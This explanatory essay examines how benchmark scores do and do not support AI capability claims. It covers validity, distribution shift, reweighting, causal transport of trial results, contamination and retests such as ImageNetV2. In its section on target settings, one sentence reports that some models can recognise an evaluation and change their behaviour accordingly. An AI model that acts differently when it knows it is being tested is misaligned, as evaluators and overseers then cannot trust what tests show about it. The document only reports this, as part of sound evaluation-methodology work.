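# Evidence from Outside the Benchmark: How New Settings Bear on AI Capability Claims

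## What does a benchmark score claim, and what counts as outside evidence?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. The score is usually the percentage of tasks that a system got right. Most people care about this percentage as a sign of whether the system can do something practical, such as repair software or advise a patient. A capability claim is a statement about what a system can do that goes beyond the score supporting it.

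Claims based on a benchmark score can go far beyond what the benchmark tests. In the talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Reuel discusses GPQA, a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The AI company Anthropic cited one of its models' 87% score as evidence of graduate-level reasoning. Another reader might conclude from the same score that the model can write a research paper, or only that it can help with school homework. Reuel doubts that the answers establish even graduate-level reasoning, and Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, object more generally to inferring general reasoning from exam questions. Benchmarks can also affect regulation. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act lists them among the indicators of whether a model poses systemic risk, and developers of models found to pose such risk face heavier obligations.

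Benchmarks began as a way to curb exaggerated claims about AI. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces them to DARPA, the US defence research agency, which had funded decades of grand promises about machine intelligence. In the late 1980s, DARPA began to set concrete problems with public data and to score entrants on data they had not seen. Researchers now use the same kind of score to support claims about general capability.

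### From a score to a saving

Suppose that an AI system scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 faults from open-source software projects. (The figure is only for illustration: the best systems had reached 80.9% by February 2026.) A firm that maintains software hears of the score and wonders whether to buy. Between the score and the purchase lie several statements, each wider than the last. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general pattern as

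$$M \wedge A \rightarrow I,$$

where a measurement $M$ supports an inference $I$ only together with assumptions $A$. Every step up adds assumptions.

The most limited claim a benchmark score supports is that the system passed, for example, 60% of these items. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how each item starts from a fault that one person reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and another person fixed. The AI system receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change without seeing the tests. A program then runs tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, along with tests that passed both before and after and should still pass. The system gets credit for an item only if every test passes, so a score of 60% means it earned credit for 300 of the 500 items.

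Even this modest statement depends on more than the model. A harness, the software around a model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and repeated attempts, can raise or lower the result. The research group Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 items. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, it significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, so its scores from before and after that date do not come from quite the same test. Evaluators also differ in elicitation, the effort they put into prompts, tools, training and computing budget to bring out a model's best performance. The scoring rule can also be wrong. OpenAI audited 138 items that one of its models did not reliably solve and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, often tests that reject a correct fix. That is about 82 items, a sixth of the benchmark, so a score of 60% may understate what a system did. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro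 as a successor, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were also broken.

One step up is the statement that the system would pass about 60% of further items of the same kind. The US standards institute NIST separates the two in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*: benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed questions, generalized accuracy is performance on the larger population of similar ones. If the 500 items were independent random draws from such a population, the standard error would be

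$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{500}} \approx 0.022,$$

which gives a 95% interval of roughly 56% to 64%. Two systems can therefore differ clearly on the fixed questions while the evidence leaves open which would do better on the population.

Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that suffice for this step: the items are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. SWE-bench Verified has enough items but fits the other two conditions poorly, and the standard error doesn't account for this. Its items come from only 12 projects, and engineers chose them from 1,699 candidates for being clear and fairly tested. It also has contamination, meaning that test questions or close copies appear in a model's training data. OpenAI found that every leading model it probed could reproduce, for some items, either the human fix or exact details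 of the problem statement.

"It can fix software faults" names an ability, whereas the earlier statements described a set of test items. It assumes that faults in well-known Python libraries represent software faults in general, and that passing the tests amounts to fixing the fault. The second assumption is weaker than it appears. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing changes by agents of 2024 and 2025. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains the logical difficulty with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle that any set of observations fits many rival generalizations equally well. Three hundred passes fit "repairs software faults", but they also fit "repairs small, clearly described faults in Python" and "recalls published fixes". These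 descriptions imply the same results on every test item but different results on the next fault in an unpublished program, so adding more items of the old kind may not help to choose between them.

Adding "it will do so in this firm" gives the claim a target setting, which is the users, tasks, tools, standards and period that the claim is about. The firm's setting may involve distribution shift, a difference between test and target in which cases occur or in how cases relate to correct outcomes. For example, most of the firm's faults may be in old Java code, which changes the cases, or its reviewers may refuse a change that an open-source project would accept, which changes what counts as correct. The system also differs, since the firm will use a commercial product and not the evaluator's harness. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*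 (2026), some models can tell an evaluation from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly. This evaluation awareness creates a further difference between test and target that better questions cannot remove.

Last comes "it will save the firm time". Here the quantity itself is new, hours in place of faults fixed, and it depends on what the staff would have done unaided. Uplift is the improvement in people's results when they have an AI system, compared with not having it. A toy calculation shows how loosely uplift hangs on the score. Let a developer need $t$ minutes to fix a fault by hand and $c$ minutes to brief the system and check its attempt, and let the attempt be acceptable with probability $p$. If failed attempts are worthless and checking catches all of them, the average saving per fault is

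$$pt - c.$$

With $t = 60$ and $p = 0.6$, the firm gains only if briefing and checking take less than 36 minutes. If its reviewers accept just half of the changes that pass the tests, $p$ drops to 0.3 and the limit to 18 minutes. The benchmark does not measure $c$. To decide whether to buy, the firm also needs to know other things, such as whether the saving is worth the price and how the quality of the code changes over the years.

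Reynolds argues that good evidence for each step in a chain of inference does not support the whole chain unless each step ends where the next begins. Adjacent steps have to match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period, or someone has to supply separate evidence for the join between them. Suppose the firm runs its own trial and finds that its developers do save time. The trial may be sound, but it bypasses the benchmark, so it gives the firm no reason to expect that the next model, with a higher score, will save more. Reynolds also cites a case where the join failed. Vendors of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations (invented or false content) because of how they had built them, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

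### Validity, novelty and rank

Two terms from psychology and social science describe how the inference from a score to a capability claim can go wrong. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, tasks, settings and times. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) defines them side by side, and Keller, Steed and Bergman's *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* treats them as separate open problems. A coding score can fail on either count alone. If a model passes by recalling published fixes, the score does not measure fault repair, even though it might hold up on other famous projects. If a model can repair faults in Python but not in Java, the test measured a real ability that does not carry over. Some writers merge the two, including *Evaluating AI Evaluation*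 (2024), which follows the psychologist Samuel Messick in making external validity a part of construct validity. Separating them is still useful, because a test that measures the wrong thing needs replacing, while a result that does not carry over may need only a narrower claim.

"Out-of-distribution" causes more confusion because it means that cases come from a different source than some reference set, and writers often don't say whether that set is the model's training data or the benchmark. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the training data. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, does too, and tries to check that its cases differ from this reference by estimating how much its images overlap in meaning with the training data of open models. A firm's Java faults are out-of-distribution relative to SWE-bench Verified, but a model may have trained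 on a lot of similar Java. A new Python fault in one of the benchmark's 12 projects is the reverse case, close to the benchmark but absent from the training data. A poor result on the Java faults would be evidence against applying the benchmark score to Java, but would not by itself show that the model handles novelty badly.

A score also contains two kinds of information, and one may hold in a new setting when the other doesn't. The level is the absolute score, such as 60%, and the ranking is a system's place among others. A firm that has already decided to buy one of two products needs only the ranking, but a firm deciding whether to hand over its repair queue needs the level. Instead of a percentage, some evaluators report a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. A time horizon is easier to picture, but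 it also comes from a particular set of tasks, so applying it to other work requires the same inferences.

### How often benchmarks define what they measure

Readers could at least see a benchmark's assumptions if its designers said exactly what ability it measures and why its tasks represent that ability. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often designers do this. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for language model benchmarks cut these to 2,189, and screening by a language model cut them to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read those papers, kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and coded each benchmark for the ability it named, its tasks, its scoring and the claims made for it.

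Of the 445 benchmarks, 78.2% had a definition of what they were meant to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% were for contested concepts such as "harmlessness", which have many competing definitions or no clear one. Only about four in ten benchmarks therefore had a widely agreed definition. Just over half (53.4%) came with any evidence that they measured what they were meant to. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare systems, and without these, a reader cannot tell whether one system's lead is due to chance. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting.

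These figures describe what designers wrote down, and a benchmark with no definition may still be useful. The coding also involved judgement, and two reviewers who independently read 46 of the papers reached moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and these matter a great deal in practice.

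A follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), tested the labels by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing the rankings. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" name separate abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. Often they did not. One measure from a benchmark of social bias ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like other tests of bias. A benchmark's name is therefore weak evidence of what a high score on it shows. These results do not prove that there is only one underlying ability, since developers tend to improve many things at once and distinct abilities could rise together.

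### Kinds of outside evidence

Cross-context evidence is a result on the same claimed capability from a setting other than the original test. For example, it includes results from trying the system on last month's faults, but not from rerunning the same 500 items with a better harness. The table lists kinds of cross-context evidence, roughly from nearest to the original test to furthest from it.

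| Evidence | What it observes | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh questions | Success on new items of the same kind, ideally written after the model's training | Same format and scoring as before; the new items may be harder or easier |
| Altered questions | Whether success survives changes of wording, numbers or irrelevant detail | The change may alter the difficulty or spoil the question |
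| Realistic tasks judged by people | Whether practitioners would accept the work | High cost, small samples, judges who disagree |
| Randomised trials with users | What people achieve with the system and without it | Slow, so the systems age; easy-to-score outcomes may replace the real skill |
| Usage records | What people actually use the system for | Users pick the tasks; records seldom show whether the output was right |
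| Surveys | What people believe the system does for them | Impressions can be wrong, even about direction |
| Incident reports | Harm or failure that someone noticed | No count of the uses that went well, or of failures nobody saw |

Evaluators use some of these kinds of evidence more than others. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a review of 84 papers in which 83% of the evaluations measured technical performance, 30% included an evaluation centred on people, and 15% did both. Limited resources are part of the reason. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective but recommends them where time, expertise or money is short. OpenAI describes its GDPval evaluation as resource-intensive. Experts write its professional tasks, and trained reviewers grade them.

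Evidence gathered further from a benchmark is not necessarily better. A randomised trial can test fairly directly whether AI will save a firm time, but it can go wrong in the same way a benchmark does. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a trial may score only the part of a job that AI makes easier, or reward fluent and wordy output. Surveys have a worse problem, because they rely on people's own estimates. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks by 16 developers. The developers estimated afterwards that the tools had cut their working time by 20%, but the measured effect was a 19% increase, so a survey alone would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

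Outside evidence can raise or lower an estimate of capability. How far it should do so depends on rules for weighing evidence, which this list does not cover. Even the weakest kinds of outside evidence can settle some questions. For example, one well-documented incident shows that a failure is possible, whatever the benchmark score, but not how often it happens.

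## Can performance in a new setting be calculated from test results?

Performance in a new setting can sometimes be calculated as a simple weighted average, but the numbers that go into it are hard to know. To predict how well a system will do in a firm, an evaluator needs to know how often each kind of task comes up there and how often the system would succeed at it. A test measures success rates only on its own tasks and under its own conditions, so every prediction assumes that some of these rates also hold in the firm.

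### How settings differ

Distribution shift covers several differences between test and target, and they affect the calculation in different ways.

| What differs | Example | Effect on the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of cases | The firm has more hard faults than the benchmark | The known success rates get new weights |
| Correct answer or success rate for a given case | The same request arrives without context that the test supplied | The old rate for that kind of case no longer applies |
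| Cases never tested | Faults in a programming language that the benchmark leaves out | No rate exists, only the limits of 0% and 100% |
| Scoring standard | Reviewers reject changes that pass the automatic tests | The evaluator needs rates for another definition of success |
| Users | Staff write vaguer requests, or catch more mistakes | The mix, the rates or both may change |
| Period | Software libraries, or the AI product itself, change during the year | Any of the above may change |

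In machine learning, *covariate shift* means that some inputs become more or less common while the relation between inputs and correct outputs stays the same. When that relation changes, researchers often call it *concept drift*. The distinction is less clear for language models. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts the scoring rule as part of the distribution, because a new rule can turn a success into a failure even if the input stays the same. It also points out that in interactive use, the cases depend on the model's behaviour. For example, a vague answer brings a follow-up question that no fixed test contained.

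### The arithmetic

Suppose an evaluator sorts tasks into types. Type $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the test, where the system succeeds at rate $a_k$, and a share $q_k$ of the target setting, where it succeeds at rate $b_k$. Expected performance in the two settings is

$$S_{\text{test}} = \sum_k p_k a_k, \qquad S_{\text{target}} = \sum_k q_k b_k,$$

and the difference between them splits into two parts:

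$$S_{\text{target}} - S_{\text{test}} = \underbrace{\sum_k (q_k - p_k)\,a_k}_{\text{change of mix}} + \underbrace{\sum_k q_k\,(b_k - a_k)}_{\text{change within types}}.$$

In a hypothetical test, 80% of the tasks are easy and 20% are hard. The system succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones, so it scores $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 80\%$. In a firm that uses the system, 30% of the tasks are easy and 70% are hard. If the success rates carry over, the expected score in the firm is $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 55\%$, which is 25 points lower only because more of the tasks are hard.

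Suppose also that the firm's hard tasks often lack background information that the test provided, and this cuts success on them from 40% to 25%. The expected score falls to $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.25 = 44.5\%$. The further loss of 10.5 points comes from a change within one type of task, and nobody could have found it by looking at the test results more closely.

Finally, suppose 10% of the firm's cases are of a type the test did not include, while the other 90% keep the proportions just given. Those 90% contribute $0.9 \times 44.5\% \approx 40\%$. The untested cases add nothing if the system fails on all of them and 10 points if it succeeds on all, so the calculation gives only a range of about 40% to 50%. To narrow the range, the evaluator has to test some of the new cases or find a reason to expect a particular success rate on them, such as an empirical link between scores on old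 and new tests.

### Splitting a drop into causes

How much of the drop is attributed to the task mix and how much to the success rates depends on which is changed first. In the example, the evaluator changed the mix first and attributed 25 points to the mix and 10.5 to the missing context. If the success rates are changed first, missing context accounts for only 3 points, because few tasks in the test's mix are hard, and the change of mix accounts for 32.5. The total is 35.5 points either way, but the split differs because each change makes the other's effect worse.

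Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by comparing success rates on a mix that lies between the two settings. They write $P$ for the training or test distribution, $Q$ for the target, and $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ for the expected error on a case $x$ in each. They then define a shared distribution $S$, which gives most weight to cases that are common in both:

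$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

The rise in error from $P$ to $Q$ becomes a sum of three differences:

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big) + \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P] + \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big).$$

The middle difference isolates the change in how cases relate to outcomes. The first and last measure the change in the mix of cases, from the test to the shared cases and from the shared cases to the target. In the invented example, before the untested cases are added, the shared mix is about 58% easy and 42% hard. The successive losses are 10.8, 6.2 and 18.4 points, so missing context accounts for 6.2 points and the mix for the rest. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that other shared distributions are possible, but they found that the choice had little effect on their broad conclusions.

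The researchers tried the method on shifts whose causes they already knew. A simple classifier trained on census data from West Virginia was 70% accurate at predicting whether people there had jobs, but only 61% accurate in Maryland. They had deliberately left education out of the data. People in Maryland tend to have more education, so people who looked alike in the remaining data had different chances of employment in the two states. The decomposition attributed much of the loss in accuracy to a change in the relation between cases and outcomes. A new model trained on West Virginia data that included education was 70% accurate in Maryland.

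This experiment also shows that the line between the two kinds of change depends on what the evaluator records. Education looked like a change within types only because the data left it out. The same could apply to the missing context at the invented firm. Suppose the system succeeds on 40% of hard tasks with context and 10% without, and half of the firm's hard tasks lack it. The system's average on the firm's hard tasks is then 25%, as before, but an evaluator who had tested both kinds of hard task could have predicted it from the mix alone.

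The causes need different remedies. A model that Cai and colleagues trained only on people aged 25 or under reached 66% accuracy on the general population, and adding data from all ages raised this to 73%. When young people were merely over-represented, giving more weight to the older people already in the data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. To separate the causes, the researchers needed correct outcomes from both the training setting and the target setting, so the decomposition explains a drop that someone has already measured. Anyone forecasting performance before deployment has to assume the middle difference is zero or estimate it from other evidence.

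### Reweighting and overlap

If only the mix differs, importance weighting turns test results into a forecast. Each test result counts in proportion to how much more common its type is in the target than in the test:

$$S_{\text{target}} = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\frac{q(X)}{p(X)}\,c(X)\right],$$

where $c(X)$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. In the example, an easy task gets a weight of $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$ and a hard one $0.7/0.2 = 3.5$. If the test has 500 tasks, the system passes 360 easy and 40 hard ones, and the weighted total is $0.375 \times 360 + 3.5 \times 40 = 275$, or 55% of 500.

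Real cases are seldom labelled as easy or hard. An evaluator can instead train a classifier to tell test cases from target cases and calculate weights from its probabilities, which is how Cai and colleagues estimate their shared distribution. To forecast performance by reweighting, the evaluator needs a sample of the firm's tasks but no graded answers to them.

The method works only if every type of case in the target also appears in the test, a requirement known as overlap. Where $p(x)$ is zero, the weight is undefined, and the evaluator can again give only a range. Thin overlap makes the forecast imprecise. With 400 easy and 100 hard tasks, the original 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points, and the reweighted 55% has one of about 7. If the test contained only five hard tasks, one more success among them would raise the forecast by 14 points. If missing context has changed the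 success rate, a larger test will narrow the margin of error without correcting the forecast.

### Which differences have to be known?

A firm may also want to use a trial run elsewhere to estimate an effect in its own setting, such as the time an AI system would save. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) worked out when this is justified. They call an effect *transportable* if a researcher can compute it for a new population from an experiment in the old population, observations of the new one, and stated assumptions about where the two differ.

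Their first example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older. If the treatment works equally well in both cities for people of the same age, the effect in New York is

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z).$$

Here $z$ is the age group, the star marks New York, and $do(x)$ means that an experimenter assigned the treatment. The formula weights the age-specific results from Los Angeles by New York's age distribution. The same method applies to a coding assistant. Suppose that, in a trial with equal numbers of junior and senior developers, the assistant saves juniors 20 minutes per task and seniors 5, for an average of 12.5 minutes. A firm where only 20% of the developers are junior should expect an average saving of 8 minutes.

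The same calculation can mislead when the recorded variable is a proxy for the one that matters. Pearl and Bareinboim use language skill as a proxy for age, and job title could be a similar proxy in the coding trial. Suppose that experience determines the time saved but the trial recorded only titles. If the firm's developers are as experienced as those in the trial but get the title "senior" sooner, the trial's plain average of 12.5 minutes is correct, and reweighting by title introduces an error. If they are more experienced, some reweighting is needed. Title data can look identical in both cases, however much is collected, so telling them apart requires knowing how the firm promotes people.

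Pearl and Bareinboim treat transport, the use of a trial's result in a new population, as a causal question. They draw a diagram of which variables influence which, and mark each variable that may work differently in the two populations. A difference in who would choose the treatment does not matter, because random assignment in the trial removed its influence. Researchers can correct for a difference in age by weighting the trial's effect for each age group by that group's share of the new population. A variable that the treatment itself changes, such as how carefully developers check code once they have an assistant, requires different weights. If every variable may work differently, researchers have to estimate the effect from the new population alone.

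Few firms could draw such a diagram with confidence, and Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that their method requires a lot of background knowledge. They also observe that researchers would rather list threats to a result, which looks prudent, than risk criticism by stating the assumptions that would justify applying it elsewhere. But a buyer can check a stated assumption, such as "we assume that developers with equal experience save equal time", which makes it more useful than a warning that results may vary.

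### Why novelty is hard to establish

Some evaluators try to measure how well a model handles unfamiliar cases in general, and use the result as a guide to untested settings. This was fairly simple when models learned from one known collection of data. ImageNet-C, for example, consists of photographs with added blur, noise and similar damage, which the training photographs of the time lacked.

Today's image models train on much of the web, where blurred pictures are common. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched a large web-scraped collection and easily found pictures resembling those in ImageNet-C, the older test set. A good score on blurred photographs may therefore mean that a model handles novelty well, or only that it has seen a lot of blur. *LAION-C* introduces six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph from small tiles that are themselves other pictures.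 The evidence that these are novel is still only indirect. It consists of the look-alikes found for the old distortions, models' lower scores on the new ones, and a statistical measure of distance from the web images, which was about 70 for the new set and about 40 for the old.

The drop in scores is the weakest of these signs of novelty. Distortions can make a picture hard by destroying information, whether or not a model has encountered them before, and the designers tuned the strongest versions until people or a standard model could only guess. If the aim is to learn how models perform on novel cases, using low scores to establish novelty is also circular. *OODBench* raises a more basic problem. The categories in web-scale data are open-ended, so nobody can list them and pick one that is missing.

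A text question can pose a familiar problem in new words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for training examples that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They searched the public training data of Olmo 3, a language model, covering 1% of the data from its main training phase and all of the data from later phases. They found such duplicates for every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of the problems they checked from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Standard filters, which mostly look for matching strings of text, would each have removed at most 6.5% of the duplicates.

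The same researchers then trained the model on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by the same amount on the half the model had not seen. The gain on unseen items was still 10 to 11 points when duplicates made up about 4 in 10,000 training examples, the rate the researchers estimated for real training data. Withholding some questions from a benchmark therefore does not make them new to a model that has trained on similar ones. Scores on a related benchmark stayed flat, which suggests that the model had learned the style of MuSR more than reasoning in general, but this evidence is weak because the model was close to guessing on that benchmark from the start.

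Researchers can be nearly certain that a setting is new to a model if they control everything the model learns from. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a small model trained only on simple, machine-written stories that should contain no typing errors, then adds errors to the text. However, nobody would deploy this model. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) notes that training large models from scratch would also give a clean test, but would be very expensive. Without control over the training data, a drop in score may reflect distance from everything the model has seen, not just from the dataset the researchers had in mind.

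A buyer often doesn't need to know whether the firm's cases are new to the model. To calculate the firm's weighted average, the buyer needs success rates on its types of case, whatever the model saw in training. Training data matters more when the buyer has to guess the rate for an untested type, but the evidence about whether that type is new to the model is then usually poor.

### Why scores by category are worth more than an average

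Suppose the publisher of the invented test reports only the 80% average and the 80/20 mix. That average is consistent with success rates on easy and hard tasks of 90% and 40%, 100% and 0%, or 75% and 100%. In the firm with mostly hard tasks, these pairs would give overall success rates of 55%, 30% and 92.5%, a range of more than 60 points. If the publisher also reported the two category scores, the firm's overall rate could be calculated exactly, provided the category rates carry over.

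Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, builds an economic model around this problem. The title refers to the uneven performance of AI systems across tasks. Gans shows that losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when an organisation relies most on the tasks that the system handles worst. For a benchmark that gives equal weight to $n$ categories with error rates $e_k$, this follows in one line:

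$$\sum_k q_k e_k - \frac{1}{n}\sum_k e_k = n\,\mathrm{Cov}(q_k, e_k).$$

The covariance is positive when the categories the organisation uses more tend to have higher error rates. A firm that uses the system mainly where it is strong will do better than the benchmark suggests. Gans concludes that providers should publish performance by category so each organisation can apply its own weights.

A companion paper, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), gives a reason to expect disappointment more often than pleasant surprise. Gans compares a model's knowledge to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, where the long spans are the weak ones. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so they experience an average of $0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8$ metres. A benchmark with one question per span would measure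 the 5-metre average instead. Doubling the number of pillars halves every span, but the longer spans still make up 80% of the distance, so on this account better models remain just as uneven in relative terms.

The result depends on users' tasks falling evenly along the bridge. Real users learn to avoid tasks on which the system fails, and Gans also models a user who can see which spans are safe. This user benefits from the system even when relying on it blindly would not be worthwhile. Usage records are therefore needed to determine whether the system performs better or worse in use than on the benchmark. Gans recommends reporting the average alongside the spread between categories or the lowest category score, scores reweighted for a few typical workplaces, and a separate result for rare but serious failures.

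Category scores help only if success rates are fairly even within each category. *OmniStepBench* (2026) reports scores for six groups, divided by whether the input is text alone or includes other media, and by whether the task takes one step, several steps, or several steps with tools. These scores are more informative than one total, but the paper assigns each source benchmark as a whole to a single group. A firm whose multi-step tasks are unusually long could still get a poor forecast from the multi-step score.

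### When the evidence settles the decision

How much detail a firm needs depends on what it has to decide. Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, propose a criterion: equal evidence must imply equal action. If two candidates have the same benchmark results, the right decision about them must also be the same. With $E(s)$ for the evidence on candidate $s$ and $D(s)$ for the right action, the benchmark is complete for that decision when some rule $\phi$ gives

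$$D(s) = \phi(E(s)) \quad \text{for every } s.$$

Suppose the invented firm will deploy any system that succeeds on at least half of its tasks. Two systems both average 80% on the test, one with rates of 90% and 40% in the two task categories and the other with 100% and 0%. If those rates carry over, the first would succeed on 55% of the firm's tasks and the second on 30%, so the firm should deploy only the first. The average is therefore not enough to make this decision, even with rankings or error bars computed from it. Category scores would be enough, unless missing context hurts some systems more than others with the same scores.

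Mansouri and Arai demonstrate the problem in a synthetic experiment. They used conformal prediction, which uses past errors to draw intervals meant to contain the true value a chosen share of the time, here 95%. The intervals contained the quantity that the benchmark measured in 94.98% of cases, but the quantity that mattered for deployment in only 10.07%. The share fell because the researchers created an artificial space of candidates and made the deployment outcome depend partly on something the benchmark did not measure. The 10.07% figure shows how badly a well-calibrated interval can fail on another quantity, but it is not an estimate of how often real AI evaluations fail.

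The construction also shows why a more accurate benchmark may not help. For a candidate $c$, the error in predicting the deployment outcome is at most

$$\delta_c + R_c\,g,$$

where $\delta_c$ is the error on what the benchmark measures, $g$ is the strength of the outcome's dependence on what it leaves out, and $R_c$ is how far the candidate could vary in that respect. Perfect measurement sets $\delta_c$ to zero and leaves the rest. At the largest $g$ in the experiment, perfect benchmark results settled the decision for only 45.4% of candidates. Intervals widened to allow for the unmeasured part recovered 94.91% coverage, but an evaluator can widen them correctly only with a sound estimate of how large that part is.

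The criterion can also make a benchmark look worse than it is if applied strictly. Mansouri and Arai used a public toxicology dataset to ask whether a compound's results on seven laboratory tests determine its result on an eighth. In 97.9% of cases, compounds with identical results on the seven tests differed on the eighth. But predicting the majority result among matching compounds was wrong for only 1.19% of new compounds. Running the eighth test wherever the evidence left doubt cut the error rate to 0.027%, but this meant testing more than 99% of compounds. The extra testing was therefore worthwhile only if a test cost less than 1.18% as much as a wrong decision. In a materials dataset, where the majority rule was wrong 20.3% of the time, the limit was 20.7%. Mansouri and Arai also give a version of the criterion based on expected losses, which suits most firms better than requiring certainty.

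The same reasoning applies to the forecast of 40% to 50% for the hypothetical firm. If the system is worth having at 35%, the firm can adopt it without testing the remaining tenth of its cases, and if the firm needs 60%, it can reject the system without testing them. Paying to test those cases is worthwhile only if the firm's requirement falls inside the range, such as 45%.

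## Do scores and rankings survive new test questions?

Reweighting a benchmark score assumes that a system would do as well on new questions of each type as it did on the old ones. Researchers can check this by writing new questions of the same type and testing the same systems on them. Scores often fall when they do, sometimes by more than ten points. Rankings usually change less than scores, but those of language models and agents are less stable than those in the best-known retest, which used photographs.

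### A second ImageNet

ImageNet is a benchmark of photographs that models sort into 1,000 categories. By 2019, researchers had competed on the same test images for almost a decade, and many suspected that models had become good at those particular images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by repeating the original procedure. They took candidates from Flickr, the photo site behind the original set, and used only pictures uploaded at around the same time as the originals. Paid online workers looked at grids of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a named category. Each grid included a few original test images, so the researchers could compare how often workers selected old and new pictures. They then chose ten new pictures per category to match the selection rates of the old ones.

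Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new test. The best model on the old test dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss that Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress in the field. The order of the models hardly changed. The model that ranked first on the old test came third on the new one, and the model that had ranked fourth came first, but only 0.4 points had separated the two on the old test. AlexNet, the network whose 2012 win on ImageNet set off the boom in deep learning, ranked 64th on both tests. Anyone who had chosen the top model on the old test would have been less than a tenth of a point below the best score on the new one.

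Some later work cites this study for the opposite of what it found. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the classic result that ranks fall under a modest shift, but the study found a fall in scores, not in ranks.

To find out why, Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts. Let $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ be a model's error rates on the old and new test sets, and $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ its error rates on all the pictures that each procedure could have produced. Then

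$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'}).$$

The three brackets stand for tuning to the old test pictures, a difference in the kind of picture, and chance in drawing the new set. With 10,000 new pictures, chance accounts for about 1 point at most. Tuning should have hurt the later models most, because their designers had the most old results to learn from. But the more accurate models, which were mostly later ones, lost slightly less, and each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new one. The difference in the kind of picture is therefore the most likely explanation, although tuning that lowered every model's score by the same amount would also fit the results.

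Further test sets drawn from the same candidate pictures support this explanation. The original retest averaged 11.8 points below the old test. When the researchers kept only pictures that workers had selected more often, average accuracy was 3.2 points below the old test, and with the most frequently selected pictures it was 2.1 points above. All three sets contain correctly labelled pictures of the same categories, but their average scores differ by as much as 14 points.

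*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later found a flaw in the matching. Roughly ten workers judged each picture, so its selection rate was a rough estimate, and a few lucky votes could get a hard picture into the new set. Measuring the rates again and correcting for this bias left only 3.6 of the 11.7 lost points unexplained. Most of the drop therefore came from how the researchers had chosen the new pictures. The drop is weak evidence that the models had overfitted, but good evidence that a score can depend on details of test construction that researchers may not think to report.

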